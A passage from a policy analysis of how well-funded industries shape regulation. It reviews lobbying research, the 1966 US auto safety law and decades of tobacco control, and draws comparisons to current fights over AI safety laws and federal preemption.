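| President's administration on the other side | 29% | 6% |

Poor defenders of the status quo did much better than rich challengers. The administration's position mattered far more than money. After four years, the advantage of more resources had weakened for defenders and was no longer statistically significant for challengers.

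The book's claim that the wealthier side tends to win when the imbalance is large seems too strong, since it rests on only 19 issues. The wealthier side won six of the seven issues where it defended existing policy, but only five of the twelve where it wanted change. That 42 percent success rate is almost exactly the rate at which policy changed across all 98 issues.

Business won nine of eleven fights with labour unions, but only nine of sixteen against coalitions that included citizen groups. These numbers are small and may be out of date, since the data come from before the *Citizens United* ruling and the growth of super PACs. In *"Lobbying and Policy Change" 20 years later*, Pfaff, Baumgartner and colleagues revisit the same issues to see whether the winners have kept their gains and whether business has become stronger.

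In AI policy, the advantage of defending existing policy helps companies oppose a federal safety law and helps the pro-safeguard side oppose preemption of state laws. The table suggests that neither side can count on this advantage if the president is on the other side.

### Whose preferences does policy follow?

*Testing Theories of American Politics* (Gilens and Page, 2014) found that the views of affluent Americans and the positions of major interest groups both predicted policy, while the views of average citizens had almost no independent effect. Gilens and Page took 1,779 survey questions about proposed policy changes from 1981 to 2002 and checked whether the government made each change within four years. They then compared the influence of all three groups in one statistical model, using people at the middle of the income distribution to represent average citizens and people richer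 than 90 percent of Americans to represent the affluent. Many newspapers reported the study as showing that America was an oligarchy.

The affluent and the middle class mostly want the same things, which makes their influence hard to separate. Bashir (2015) argued that this made the model prone to underestimate the middle class's influence by a wide margin, and noted that the model explained only about 7 percent of the variation in outcomes. In *When Do the Rich Win?* (2017), Branham, Soroka and Wlezien found that majorities of the two groups disagreed on just 185 of the 1,779 questions. The rich got their way on 53 percent of those and the middle class on 47 percent, which is not a significant difference.

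The critics make a stronger case than Gilens and Page on whether average citizens lack influence, but they don't show that the public gets what it wants. Gilens and Page found that even when 80 percent of the public favoured a change, it happened only about 43 percent of the time. The critics also don't refute the finding that business groups' positions predicted policy better than those of mass-membership groups, and few AI safety groups have many members.

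*Lobbying and Democracy* (2025) estimates that lobbying moved the votes of members of Congress slightly toward local opinion, rather than away from it, on the environment, health care, immigration and trade. Conservative groups mostly lobbied members from conservative districts. These results fit Hall and Deardorff's account of lobbyists helping their allies. But the study uses campaign contributions as a stand-in for lobbying contacts, and because it covers only votes, it can't detect influence over which bills get a vote.

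Business has a worse record in European research than in American research. Dür, Bernhagen and Marshall (2015), in *Interest Group Success in the European Union*, studied 70 laws that the European Commission proposed between 2008 and 2010 and the positions about 1,000 interest groups took on them. Business groups were less successful than citizen groups, partly because they were often defending existing rules against a Commission and a Parliament that wanted new ones. Defending existing policy is the strongest position in Washington but a weaker one in Brussels, because most of what the Commission formally proposes eventually becomes law in some form. The study also covers only formal proposals, so it leaves out any rules that business persuaded the Commission not to propose.

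Money also seems to matter less when the public is paying attention. Dür and Mateo (2014) studied the Anti-Counterfeiting Trade Agreement, a treaty on copyright and patents that well-funded industries supported. Citizen groups with far less money warned that the treaty threatened internet freedom, protests followed across Europe, and in July 2012 the European Parliament rejected it by 478 votes to 39. In the United States, Witko (2006) found that campaign contributions were linked to votes in Congress on obscure, non-ideological issues. However, Baumgartner and colleagues found that an issue's salience did not predict whether policy changed. Attention may affect who wins a policy dispute without making change more likely overall.

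### Why the findings seem to conflict

The largest study of lobbying finds that spending hardly predicts success, yet companies spend billions on it. There are several ways lobbying could still be worth the money.

The most important reason is that, in the 98 issues, when one side had a lot of resources, its opponents usually did too. Organisations also spend more when they expect a hard fight, so heavy spending can be a sign that they will struggle to win.

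Rich and poor groups also end up on the same side. When drug companies fought a proposal to let manufacturers make cheap generic AIDS drugs for Africa, their trade association faced ACT UP, a protest group with no lobbyists and, by its own account, no paid staff. But ACT UP's many allies helped close much of the gap in resources. Its side also included President Clinton, who adopted the policy by executive order after Congress dropped it. Because everyone on a side wins or loses together, a study that compares individual organisations will find that poor ones win about as often as rich ones.

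Sunlight Foundation's *How the Lobbying Top Tier explains an influence paradox* (2014) uses a similar argument to reconcile this research with Gilens's. Total spending on the two sides may cancel out, while the positions of a few established groups at the top still affect what passes. This is plausible, though Baumgartner and colleagues found that a side's success did not depend on whether it included groups from *Fortune* magazine's list of the 25 most powerful lobbies.

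AI safety may not fit the usual pattern, in which the two sides have similar resources. The sides could be fairly even on a bill if Anthropic and the trial lawyers join the safety groups. If the safety groups have to fight alone, the contest would be lopsided, which was rare in the sample.

Another explanation is that influence often doesn't show up in votes. The 98 issues came from lobbyists, so they could not include a problem that no organisation was working on. Existing policy may reflect past lobbying, in which case a company that succeeds in keeping it unchanged is still benefiting from its earlier lobbying. A legislator can also vote as a lobbyist wants but do little else to help, which the voting record wouldn't show. One lobbyist told Baumgartner and colleagues about an ally who had voted against a bill, as the lobbyist wanted, but wouldn't press other legislators to do the same.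 The lobbyist believed the ally was hoping to raise money from business, particularly the technology industry.

Finally, a few words in a law can be worth more than the decision to pass it. In 2004, Congress let multinational companies bring foreign profits home at a much lower tax rate. Alexander, Mazza and Scholz (2009) calculated that companies lobbying for the provision saved more than $220 in tax for each dollar they spent on lobbying. This doesn't prove that lobbying caused the tax break, and an average from one successful campaign doesn't account for the campaigns that failed. But at that rate of return, a company can fail in most of its campaigns and still make money from lobbying.

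Studies that record only whether a bill passed miss this kind of influence. New York's RAISE Act would count as a plain win for the pro-safeguard side, despite the changes that weakened it. Changing who has to report an incident, or how large a model must be before the rules apply, can decide whether a safety law affects a company at all.

### Research on AI policy

Much less research exists on influence over AI policy. Wei, Ezell, Gabrieli and Deshpande (2024), in *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, interviewed 17 AI policy experts about regulatory capture. The experts worried mainly that capture would lead to no regulation, weak regulation, or regulation that favoured some goals too heavily.

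Agenda-setting, or influencing which problems and solutions officials consider, came up in 15 of the 17 interviews. Advocacy, including lobbying, came up in 13, and the industry's influence over academic research came up in 10. The industry's control of information came up in nine, since companies know things about their own systems that regulators don't.

These are the opinions of a small group of experts, who could be as wrong about what influence achieves as the clients who pay for it. Still, their answers fit the rest of the evidence quite well. If they are right, the companies' biggest advantage comes before anyone introduces a bill, when officials are still deciding what the problem is and have few people to ask apart from the companies.

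## How did auto safety advocates beat the car makers in 1966?

American car makers once shaped what officials thought the problem was, which is the advantage that most worried those AI policy experts. In the early 1960s, most people who worked on traffic safety blamed careless drivers and bad roads for crashes, and federal safety rules covered almost no part of the cars the public bought. In September 1966, President Lyndon Johnson signed a law that put the whole industry under federal safety standards. A Senate report that year estimated that one in six American workers made, supplied or serviced vehicles, yet nobody opposed the bill in any recorded vote.

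### Blaming the driver

Traffic deaths per 100 million miles fell from 11.4 in 1940 to 5.2 in 1961, then began to climb, reaching 5.6 in 1964. Americans were also driving more, so annual deaths rose from 38,091 in 1961 to more than 49,000 in 1965, according to the Federal Highway Administration's *Epilogue* (2024), an official history of the period.

The industry wanted better drivers and better roads, which other people would mostly pay for. It helped fund the organisations that promoted this approach. The President's Committee for Traffic Safety was officially a government body, but private groups backed by car makers and insurers paid its two top staff members. In 1961, the president of General Motors (GM) dismissed the people calling for crashproof cars as "self-styled experts".

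Some physicians and engineers had been arguing since the 1950s that car design mattered more than driver behavior. In a crash the car hits something, and a moment later the people inside hit the steering column, the dashboard or the windshield. A better design can soften this second collision, whoever caused the first. Kenneth Roberts, a congressman from Alabama, gave these researchers their first public forum. The insurer Liberty Mutual paid for a prototype safety car in 1957. William Haddon, a public health physician, wanted researchers to study accidents the way they studied diseases.

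Little came of this at first. The House twice passed a bill by Roberts that set safety requirements only for cars the government bought. The Senate did not agree to it until 1964, after Roberts offered to support a senator's bill on medical care for fishermen. Roberts lost his seat that November. Time's *Why Cars Must-and Can-Be Made Safer* reported that the car makers' trade association got the requirements softened when the government drew them up.

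### Hearings, a book and a scandal

In March 1965, Senator Abraham Ribicoff of Connecticut opened an inquiry into the federal role in traffic safety. His subcommittee held 11 hearings in a year and questioned 46 witnesses, according to the Levin Center's *Abraham Ribicoff and the Traffic Safety Hearings* (2022). One of its unpaid advisers was Ralph Nader, a young lawyer who had been writing about unsafe cars since 1959.

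Nader's book *Unsafe at Any Speed* came out in November 1965. It began with the Chevrolet Corvair, a GM car whose rear end could slide out and make it roll over, then attacked the whole traffic safety establishment. Nader testified in February 1966 that the car itself should provide a "second line of defense" when drivers make mistakes, protecting even a drunk or distracted driver and anyone that driver hit.

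GM had meanwhile set out to discredit Nader. *A Moment in Time* (Weingroff, 2021) describes how a lawyer working for the company hired private detectives, who asked Nader's friends and relatives why he was unmarried and whether he was antisemitic. The day after Nader testified, two men followed him into a Senate office building. Ribicoff's chief counsel told the senator that the incident had in effect guaranteed a strong auto safety bill.

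The press published the story in early March. On March 22, GM's president, James Roche, apologised to Nader and the subcommittee on national television, but denied some of the allegations. The book, which had been selling steadily, became a bestseller. Nader sued GM, which settled for $425,000 in 1970. Nader promised to spend the money, after expenses, on monitoring the company.

Auto safety was on the agenda before the scandal. Johnson had said in January that he would propose legislation, and he sent Congress a bill on March 2, a week before GM admitted to the investigation. But his bill only allowed the secretary of commerce to set standards, and the final law required him to. The trade paper *Automotive News* called the result "much stronger than anyone could have imagined 15 months ago", and reported that the House had toughened its version to avoid looking as if it had sold out to the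 industry.

Johnson felt the same pressure. His aide Joseph Califano recalled that people were starting to call the president soft on auto safety, "and it just bothered him" (Califano (1989), in *Interview LVI*).

### What the car makers asked for

The industry first opposed any bill. It then accepted one that would let the states set standards through their joint Vehicle Equipment Safety Commission and leave the commerce secretary free to act or not. After the headlines about GM, it asked the House for mandatory standards but still wanted a large role for the commission. Califano thought the industry controlled the commission, and he found this request the most offensive. The companies also wanted an antitrust exemption so they could work together on safety.

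The car makers' lawyer, Lloyd Cutler, tried to win over the state governors. The industry warned them that Washington would next license drivers and register cars, and keep the fees. Johnson told the governors that he had no such plans and, by Califano's account, persuaded all of them except George Romney of Michigan. The car makers also had an ally in the commerce secretary, John Connor, a former GM director who disliked mandatory standards. The White House took over the bill from him. On May 21, Califano and a colleague settled almost every open issue with the Senate Commerce Committee's staff in a couple of hours.

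The car makers did get criminal penalties removed. The Senate committee dropped them, and the administration failed to restore them in the House. That left a civil fine of up to $1,000 per violation, capped at $400,000 for any related series of violations, which was less than GM later paid Nader.

The *National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act of 1966*, as U.S. Congress passed it, still gave the regulator a lot:

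- It had to issue its first standards by January 31, 1967, basing them on existing ones, and new and revised standards a year later.
- It could inspect factories, demand records and do its own research.
- Manufacturers had to tell owners about safety defects and how to repair them, though not to pay for the repair.
- States could not keep a different standard on anything a federal standard covered, but complying with the federal standard did not protect a company from lawsuits.

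Congress therefore overrode state rules only where a federal rule had taken their place. The Act also required standards to be "practicable" and stated in "objective" terms, and it let companies challenge a standard in court before it took effect. These provisions later caused the regulator a great deal of trouble.

### How many lives did the law save?

Total traffic deaths kept rising until 1972, when 54,589 people died, but by then deaths per 100 million miles driven had fallen to 4.3. Owens reports in *Traffic Safety* that about 36,000 people died in 2019, when the death rate was a quarter of its 1970 level. That puts it somewhat above one death per 100 million miles.

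The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which now enforces the Act, estimates that its standards prevented more than 860,000 deaths between 1968 and 2019 (NHTSA's *50 Years of Vehicle Safety Standards Saved Hundreds of Thousands of Lives*). The Federal Register (2015) explains the method behind an earlier estimate. NHTSA starts with the people who died, notes which safety features their vehicles had, and calculates how many would have died without those features. As a hypothetical example, if seat belts halve the risk of death and 5,000 people died wearing them, 10,000 would have died without belts, so NHTSA would estimate that belts saved 5,000 lives.

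The earlier estimate of 613,501 lives saved from 1960 to 2012 also counted features that companies had installed before any rule required them, so it is higher than the number saved by the law alone. The Center for Auto Safety, an advocacy group, gives a much higher figure, crediting the legal changes with saving 3.5 million lives by 2014. The group seems to attribute nearly the whole fall in the death rate to those changes.

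Sceptics think the law achieved very little. Law & Liberty's *Curbing the Regulatory State* points out that the death rate fell by 3.5 percent a year both in the decades before the agency existed and afterwards. Sam Peltzman argued in 1975 that people in safer cars drive less carefully, which cancels some of the benefit. Other things also changed. Deaths dropped by almost 9,000 in 1974 alone, after an oil embargo and a national speed limit of 55 miles per hour.

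The steady trend is weaker evidence than it looks. The rate had been rising just before the Act, so a continued fall was not guaranteed, and new standards work slowly because most people still drive older cars at first. The law probably saved many lives but fewer than 860,000, since the car makers would eventually have added some of the same features.

### Airbags and the retreat to recalls

The regulator's most ambitious early rule required "passive" protection that works even if the occupants do nothing, such as airbags or automatic seat belts. In 1972, an appeals court struck down most of the rule because the crash test was not objective enough. The ruling left only one option in place, an interlock that kept a car from starting until the people in front buckled up.

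Car makers put interlocks in their 1974 models, which kept a car from starting until seat belts were fastened. Supporters estimated that interlocks might save 10,000 lives a year, but drivers flooded Congress with complaints. In 1974, Congress banned the device, along with any seat-belt buzzer that lasted more than eight seconds. This time the threat to the law came from the people it was meant to protect, who noticed the nuisance every morning, while the benefit to each of them was a slightly lower chance of dying.

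The companies kept up the pressure too. The Cry Wolf Project's *National Motor Vehicle Safety Act of 1966* quotes Lee Iacocca, then at Ford, telling President Nixon in a taped meeting that safety had "really killed all of our business". The Carter administration issued a new passive protection standard in 1977, and the Reagan administration revoked it in 1981 before it took effect. Insurance companies, which pay for injuries, sued. In *State Farm* (1983), the Supreme Court ruled that the agency had not given adequate reasons for revoking the standard. According to Nader in *Collision Course for Standards*, Cutler argued the car makers' side in the case, 17 years after he had fought the original bill. Congress did not require airbags in all new cars until 1991.

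The legal scholars Mashaw and Harfst argue in *From Command and Control to Collaboration and Deference* that experiences like these changed what the agency did. It lost six of the ten court cases over its rules in its first decade. Judges wanted real-world evidence that a technology was practicable, which was hard to supply for technology that a rule was meant to introduce. Courts readily upheld recalls of defective cars, and Congress strengthened the recall power in 1974 by making manufacturers pay for repairs. By the mid-1980s, the agency had largely stopped writing major new standards. When it resumed around 2000, it mostly required features that companies were already installing.

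Recalls are a poor substitute for standards because they fix faulty parts but do little to improve a car's basic design. In a 2008 study for Congress, the condition of the vehicle accounted for only 2.4 percent of accidents, while drivers and road conditions accounted for about 95 percent. The car makers of the 1960s were therefore mostly right about what causes crashes, but Nader argued that a well-designed car saves people whatever the cause of the crash.

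### Which conditions were present?

The table applies the six conditions for a diffuse interest to succeed, first to passing the Act and then to the fight over passive protection.

| Condition | Passing the Act, 1965–66 | Passive protection, 1969–83 |
|---|---|---|
| Entrepreneur | Nader and Ribicoff | Nader, still campaigning |
| Patron | No large donor; the Senate supplied staff and a platform | Insurers, who brought the main lawsuit |
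| Focusing event | GM's investigation of Nader | The interlock, which hurt the cause |
| Sustained salience | Yes, until the bill passed | Highest when drivers were angry at the rules |
| Alternative venue | Ribicoff's subcommittee and the White House | The Supreme Court |
| Divided industry | No | Briefly; GM joined the other opponents in the mid-1970s |

The advocates won in 1966 without a rich patron or a split among the car makers, so neither is strictly necessary. Nader lived cheaply, and a Senate subcommittee could summon executives and attract reporters at no cost to him. Keeping the law effective took longer and required lawyers, and by 1983 the public's side depended on an ally with its own concentrated interest.

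### Were the car makers just unprepared?

The advocates may have won more because their opponents were inexperienced than because the public was powerful. The industry seems to have had only a small operation in Washington. A Ford vice president spoke for the trade association at the hearings, and an outside lawyer did much of the lobbying. The association did not appoint a president based in Washington until shortly before the bill became law, and it chose Thomas Mann, a retired diplomat who had never worked with the auto industry (Time, September 1966).

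The industry did have political influence, however. It had softened the standards for government cars, and for years it had persuaded officials that car design was not the problem. It was good at this kind of quiet politics, but it defended itself badly in public.

The car makers later learned to limit the damage even when the public was angry. In 2010, as Congress considered an auto safety bill, the former NHTSA head Joan Claybrook told the Los Angeles Times (2010) that the companies had "wanted to change a lot of little words that had a major impact". More than a dozen members of the House committee where the bill started came from car-making states.

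The advocates also had the president on their side in 1966, and his party had its largest House majority since 1936. Califano doubted that anyone could have repeated his two-hour deal by 1989.

The objection is partly right. AI companies already have hundreds of lobbyists and well-funded election groups, so safety advocates should not expect them to be as unprepared as the car makers were. But better lobbying by the car makers would probably have weakened the law, perhaps by keeping the standards optional as Johnson first proposed, rather than prevented it. Deaths were rising, and the president had committed himself to a bill before most Americans had heard of Ralph Nader.

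## Why did tobacco control take decades to succeed?

Congress dealt with cigarettes a year before it dealt with cars, and the cigarette companies fared far better than the car makers. In January 1964, the surgeon general, the federal government's chief public health spokesman, published a report concluding that smoking caused lung cancer in men. In July 1965, Congress responded with a law that the companies had asked for. No federal agency gained lasting authority over cigarettes until 2009. Even in the 2010s, tobacco smoke caused about 480,000 American deaths a year, nearly one in five, according to *Surveillance for Cancers Associated with Tobacco Use*.

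Tobacco control was a harder cause than car safety. In 1965, 42.4 percent of adults smoked, and many of them enjoyed it or could not easily stop. Smoking killed people one at a time, decades after their first cigarette. The Surgeon General's 1964 report frightened smokers only briefly. U.S. News & World Report's *Smoking Scare* (1965) describes the panic as almost over by the end of March 1964. Cigarette sales in 1964 were only 3 percent below the 1963 record.

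### The warning label

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive advertising, planned to require both packs and advertisements to warn that smoking "may cause death from cancer and other diseases".

The companies hired Earle Clements, a former senator who had been one of Lyndon Johnson's most trusted aides in the Senate. His daughter was social secretary to Johnson's wife. Clements thought some kind of warning label was unavoidable. According to EBSCO, a reference publisher, he urged the six big manufacturers to ask Congress for one, because they could lobby elected politicians for milder wording than the FTC would choose.

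The industry's lobbying worked. Congress required a label reading "Cigarette smoking may be hazardous to your health", but only on packs. According to the Cry Wolf Project's *Cigarette Labeling and Advertising Act of 1965*, the law also stopped states and federal regulators from requiring anything stronger for four years. The Senate passed the bill 72 to 5. A New York Times editorial, quoted by the Schaffer Library of Drug Policy, called it "a shocking piece of special-interest legislation". In an article by Friedman for History.com, the historian Allan Brandt agrees that the rules were very weak, but thinks they showed that Congress could regulate a powerful industry at all.

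The cigarette law blocked state rules and, unlike the auto safety law of 1966, put almost nothing in their place. When the four years ran out, Congress passed a new version, with no time limit, that barred states from restricting cigarette advertising on health grounds. A court used this clause to strike down a 1992 New York City rule that required one anti-smoking advertisement on the city's taxis for every four cigarette advertisements. The label also gave the companies a defence against lawsuits by sick smokers, who could no longer easily argue that nobody had warned them.

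### Free airtime

John Banzhaf, a young lawyer, found the first way around Congress in 1967. Acting alone, he filed a complaint asking the Federal Communications Commission to apply its "fairness doctrine" to cigarette advertising. The doctrine required broadcasters to air both sides of controversial issues. The commission agreed, and stations had to air roughly one free anti-smoking message for every three cigarette advertisements, a larger campaign than any health group could have paid for.

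Television and radio stations that ran cigarette advertisements once had to run anti-smoking messages in reply. Glantz, Barnes and Eubanks (2009) argue in *Compromise or Capitulation* that these messages influenced people more than the advertisements did, and that the tobacco companies wanted the messages gone. In 1970, health advocates and the companies both accepted a law that took cigarette advertising off television and radio. Once the advertisements stopped, stations no longer had to run the anti-smoking messages, and the companies moved their marketing elsewhere.

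Glantz and his co-authors call this a strategic error by health advocates, which is plausible. Cigarette sales per adult fell while the anti-smoking messages ran and rose slightly for a few years afterwards. The ban on television advertising also solved a collective action problem for the companies, since none could safely stop advertising there while its rivals continued.

### City councils

*Tobacco War*, a history of tobacco politics in California, describes how "a small band of activists" in the early 1970s took up the idea that people should not have to breathe other people's smoke. Most people found the idea bizarre. In 1977, Berkeley passed the first modern local ordinance restricting smoking in restaurants and other public places. By 1988, nearly 400 local ordinances restricted smoking, according to Hobart, Shopland and colleagues in *The Role of Public Policy Change in Tobacco Control*,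 a monograph for the National Cancer Institute.

A 1986 surgeon general's report concluded that secondhand smoke causes lung cancer in healthy nonsmokers, which greatly helped these campaigns. Nonsmokers were the majority, and the usual reply, that smokers had chosen the risk, did not apply to them. In 1978, a pollster had warned the Tobacco Institute, the companies' trade association, that the nonsmokers' movement was the most dangerous development the industry had yet faced.

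The tobacco industry had trouble fighting local laws. City councillors depend closely on the residents who turn up at their meetings, and Hobart and colleagues think this made them more responsive than state legislators. There were also too many councils for the industry to cover. *The Tobacco Industry on Why it Needs Preemption*, a collection of industry statements compiled by Americans for Nonsmokers' Rights, quotes a Tobacco Institute spokesman who told the San Francisco Examiner in 1991, "We can't be everywhere at once". In a state capital, a company could block a bill by winning over one committee. To do the same locally, it had to send people to town after town, where its opponents already lived.

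A 1982 study for the Tobacco Institute found that its open opposition increased support for smoking restrictions, so tobacco companies worked through groups that looked independent. Philip Morris, the largest cigarette maker, gave more than $7 million to start the National Smokers Alliance in 1993. The alliance presented itself as a grassroots organisation, but in 1996 less than 1 percent of its $9 million in receipts came from members' dues.

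These groups warned restaurant owners that smoking bans would cost them 30 percent of their business. The figure came from asking owners in Beverly Hills, California, what they thought they had lost. Sales tax records later showed that restaurant revenue there rose 2.4 percent while the ban was in force, but the city had already repealed it.

Philip Morris had better evidence about its losses. In a private study of more than 22,000 smokers, the company found that those whose workplaces banned all smoking smoked 11 to 15 percent less than average and quit at a rate 84 percent higher. Some of the difference may reflect who works in such places, but the company took the findings seriously.

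Tobacco companies sometimes defeated smoking restrictions through lawsuits when persuasion failed. Puyallup, in Washington state, repealed its smoke-free restaurant law in 1994 after restaurant owners sued with money from the tobacco company R.J. Reynolds. City officials expected to win but could not afford to continue the case.

### Preemption

The industry's best response to local laws was preemption. In 1985, it backed a Florida law that cancelled the state's few local smoking ordinances and prevented new ones. Three states had preemption laws on tobacco by 1989, seven by 1991 and 30 by 1998. Some covered only advertising or sales to minors, and 14 of the 30 states blocked local rules on indoor smoking. A Philip Morris executive wrote in 1994 that the company was "dead serious about achieving pre-emption in all 50 states".

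Companies often put preemption into bills that looked like tobacco control measures. A 1991 industry memo describes a plan for friendly legislators to introduce a bill resembling what health groups wanted, while the companies appeared to oppose it. Health groups then had to choose between a weak law for the whole state and strong laws in a few cities, and the choice split some coalitions.

New local ordinances on indoor smoking peaked at 180 in 1993 and then dropped sharply. State laws that preempted local rules were probably one cause, but the most willing cities had also already acted. The preemption laws were hard to remove because repeal required winning in the state legislature, where the industry was strongest. By 1998, only Maine had repealed a preemption clause. Twenty-three states still had some form of tobacco preemption in March 2018, according to *A Qualitative Study to Explore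 Perception of Impacts of Preemption*. A federal law cancelling state AI laws would apply the same method to states.

### California's voters

California's legislature was as friendly to the tobacco industry as any. SF Weekly's *Opening Pandora's Box* (1999) recounts that an assemblyman's bill to raise the cigarette tax died in committee because he could not find one other supporter. Health groups turned the bill into a ballot initiative, Proposition 99, which raised the tax by 25 cents a pack. It passed in November 1988 with 58 percent of the vote, although the industry spent $21.4 million to supporters' $1.6 million.

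The table shows spending on Proposition 99 and six later tobacco tax measures, using figures from *Tobacco Industry Media Efforts to Defeat State Tobacco Control Ballot Initiatives*.

| Measure | Tax increase per pack | Industry spent ($ million) | Supporters spent ($ million) | Yes vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, 1988 | $0.25 | 21.4 | 1.6 | 58% |
| Massachusetts, 1992 | $0.25 | 7.1 | 1.0 | 54% |
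| Oklahoma, 2004 | $0.80 | 1.7 | 0.8 | 53% |
| Montana, 2004 | $1.00 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 63% |
| Colorado, 2004 | $0.64 | 0.1 | 2.0 | 61% |
| California, 2006 | $2.60 | 66.3 | 16.2 | 48% |
| Missouri, 2006 | $0.80 | 5.3 | 6.7 | 49% |

The side that spent more did not always win these votes. Supporters won in 1988 when the industry outspent them 13 to 1, and lost in Missouri despite outspending it. The companies spent almost nothing in Montana and Colorado, where polls showed they would lose. But they may well have defeated the 2006 California tax by spending $66 million against it, since it failed by only about four points.

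Between 1988 and 2006, voters took the anti-tobacco side on 32 of 42 statewide measures. That count overstates how often the public beat the industry, because several measures only settled how to spend tobacco money the state already had. Voters approved 14 of 20 tobacco tax increases, still a much better record than health groups had in legislatures.

Tobacco companies also tried using the ballot themselves. In 1994, they spent at least $18.9 million on Proposition 188, which would have replaced all of California's local smoking laws with a weaker state law. It led in the polls for much of the campaign but lost, according to CancerNetwork.

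Proposition 99 also gave tobacco control a permanent source of money, because a fifth of the new tax revenue went to programs to reduce tobacco use. The Los Angeles Times' *Tobacco Tax Approved but Disputed AIDS Plan Fails* put the expected revenue at $600 million a year, so a $1.6 million campaign won about $120 million a year for prevention. However, some supporters had a financial interest in the tax, which also paid for medical care for the poor, and the industry's advertisements accused doctors of wanting the money.

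The tobacco industry kept lobbying in California after it lost at the ballot. Its lobbying spending there grew from $3 million in 1995–96 to $3.4 million in 1997–98, according to UCSF (1999). It also gave more to the average state legislator ($5,117) than to the average member of Congress ($4,373).

### Leaked papers and state lawsuits

For decades, the companies won nearly every lawsuit that smokers brought, usually by arguing that the smoker had known the risk. Two things changed this in 1994. Someone leaked thousands of pages of internal papers from the tobacco company Brown & Williamson, which showed that its executives had privately accepted for years that nicotine was addictive. Mississippi also sued the companies for what it had spent on treating sick smokers under Medicaid, the public health insurance program for people with low incomes, and other states followed. The companies' main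 defence did not work well against the states, which had not chosen to smoke. The suits also forced the companies to release millions more pages of internal papers.

In 1997, the tobacco companies and the state attorneys general agreed on a national deal. The companies would pay hundreds of billions of dollars and accept regulation by the Food and Drug Administration in return for protection from many lawsuits. The deal needed an act of Congress. Senator John McCain's bill required more money and offered less legal protection than the deal, and the companies turned against it. They spent about $40 million on advertising that attacked it as a tax on working people. In June 1998, 57 senators voted to end debate on the bill, three short of the 60 needed.

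The states then settled without Congress. In November 1998, 46 of them signed an agreement under which the companies would pay $206 billion over 25 years, the largest payment any industry had made to the public, according to *Public versus internal conceptions of addiction*. The companies also gave up most outdoor advertising. The agreement could not give the FDA any authority, since only Congress could do that.

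The FDA claimed authority to regulate tobacco in 1996, on the grounds that nicotine is a drug. In March 2000, the Supreme Court ruled against it by five votes to four. One of the Court's reasons was that Congress had passed its own tobacco laws, starting with the labelling law of 1965, which suggested that it had not meant to leave the subject to the FDA.

### Why Philip Morris wanted regulation

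After 2000, Philip Morris broke with the other companies and supported a bill to put tobacco under FDA regulation. An early version failed in 2004. In June 2009, the Family Smoking Prevention and Tobacco Control Act passed the Senate 79 to 17, and President Obama signed it.

Philip Morris sold about half of the country's cigarettes, and restrictions on advertising make it harder for smaller brands to win customers from the market leader. The Act also required approval for most new products but exempted those already on sale in February 2007. Rivals called it the "Marlboro Monopoly Act", after Philip Morris's main brand. The company also wanted to restore its reputation. Glantz and colleagues cite a 1998 company paper suggesting that regulation would leave the government responsible for informing smokers about the risks. This resembles Yandle's alliance of bootleggers and Baptists, with health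 groups making the moral case.

The Act gave health groups much of what they had wanted:

- The FDA could restrict marketing, set standards for tobacco products and lower the amount of nicotine in them.
- Cigarette packs had to carry large graphic warnings.
- Cities and states regained the power to restrict cigarette advertising, which Congress had taken away in the 1960s.
- The companies had to pay for their own regulation through fees.

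However, the FDA cannot ban cigarettes or reduce nicotine to zero. Congress banned flavours such as strawberry but exempted menthol, the one that mattered commercially. States lost the power to set their own product standards. Tobacco manufacturers and growers got three non-voting seats on the FDA's scientific advisory committee, even though a federal judge had found in 2006 that the companies had violated racketeering law and corrupted the science on smoking.

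Glantz and colleagues accept that the Act had many strengths but suspect that it would protect the industry's future. They point out that health groups negotiated its terms when Republicans looked likely to stay in power, and did not ask for more after the 2008 election. The health groups and supporters in Congress believed that no bill could pass without a compromise with the industry. The defeat in 1998 is some evidence for that belief, but Democrats held much larger majorities in 2009, so Philip Morris's support may not have been essential.

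"Capture" seems too strong a word for a law that most of the other big companies opposed and that restored powers to states and cities. But Philip Morris got a regulator that could not abolish its product. The companies also kept fighting the Act in court. An appeals court struck down the first graphic warnings in 2012, the FDA issued new ones in 2020, and litigation was still delaying them in December 2022, according to *Support for pictorial health warning labels on cigarette packages*.

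### What did the delay cost?

Smoking fell throughout these fights. The rates below come from Medical Xpress' *Glance* (2014), and the annual declines are calculated from them.

| Year | Adults who smoked | Average yearly decline since previous row |
|---|---|---|
| 1965 | 42.4% | – |
| 1987 | 28.8% | 1.7% |
| 1998 | 24.1% | 1.6% |
| 2009 | 20.6% | 1.4% |

The decline was steady, and no single law stands out. News about the health risks, higher taxes, smoke-free laws and changing social norms all contributed. *50th Anniversary of the First Surgeon General's Report on Smoking and Health* (2014) estimates that tobacco control has prevented nearly 8 million deaths since 1964. This figure does not measure the harm done by the industry's resistance.

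California's decline in smoking gives a rough idea of how much harm the delay in tobacco control caused. Adult smoking there fell from 22.7 percent in 1988 to 14.0 percent in 2006, according to *A Special Role for Lawyers in a Social Norm Change Movement*, a relative decline of about 2.6 percent a year. If smoking in the whole country had fallen that fast from 1987, about 16 percent of adults would have smoked in 2009 instead of 20.6 percent. Roughly 10 million fewer people would have smoked, and many of them would have avoided an early death. The true harm could be much lower, since California's population differs from the rest of the country's and its tobacco program was not the only reason smoking fell there.

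### Which conditions were present?

| Condition | Labelling law, 1964–65 | Local laws and ballots, 1977–98 | FDA law, 1998–2009 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entrepreneur | Officials, but no outside campaigner of Nader's kind | Nonsmokers' rights activists | Health groups and allies in Congress |
| Patron | None of any size | Few at first; later, cigarette taxes | Large health organisations |
| Focusing event | The 1964 report, briefly | No single event; new evidence on secondhand smoke | The leaked papers |
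| Sustained salience | No | Yes, in one town at a time | In part |
| Alternative venue | The FTC, until Congress overrode it | City councils and the ballot | State lawsuits, but only Congress could empower the FDA |
| Divided industry | No | No | Yes |

Venues outside Congress seem to have mattered most. Health groups won little from Congress while the industry was united. The main exception was the ban on smoking on airline flights, which began with short domestic flights in 1988 despite strong opposition from the companies. Almost everything else health groups gained before 2009 came from a regulator, a council, a ballot or a court. The 1964 Surgeon General's report contained stronger evidence of harm than Nader had about the Corvair, but the cigarette makers had hired a friend of Lyndon Johnson and knew how to turn public alarm into a law they could accept. The car makers did not know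 how to do this, and Johnson opposed them.

The local campaigns succeeded without a rich patron or a split in the industry, but they were slow. More than 110 towns and counties had passed smoke-free laws before the first state did so in 1993. At the end of 2001, nearly 38 years after the surgeon general's report, no state had a comprehensive smoke-free law, according to *The Impact of State Preemption of Local Smoking Restrictions*.

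## What did financial reformers win after 2008, and how much did they keep?

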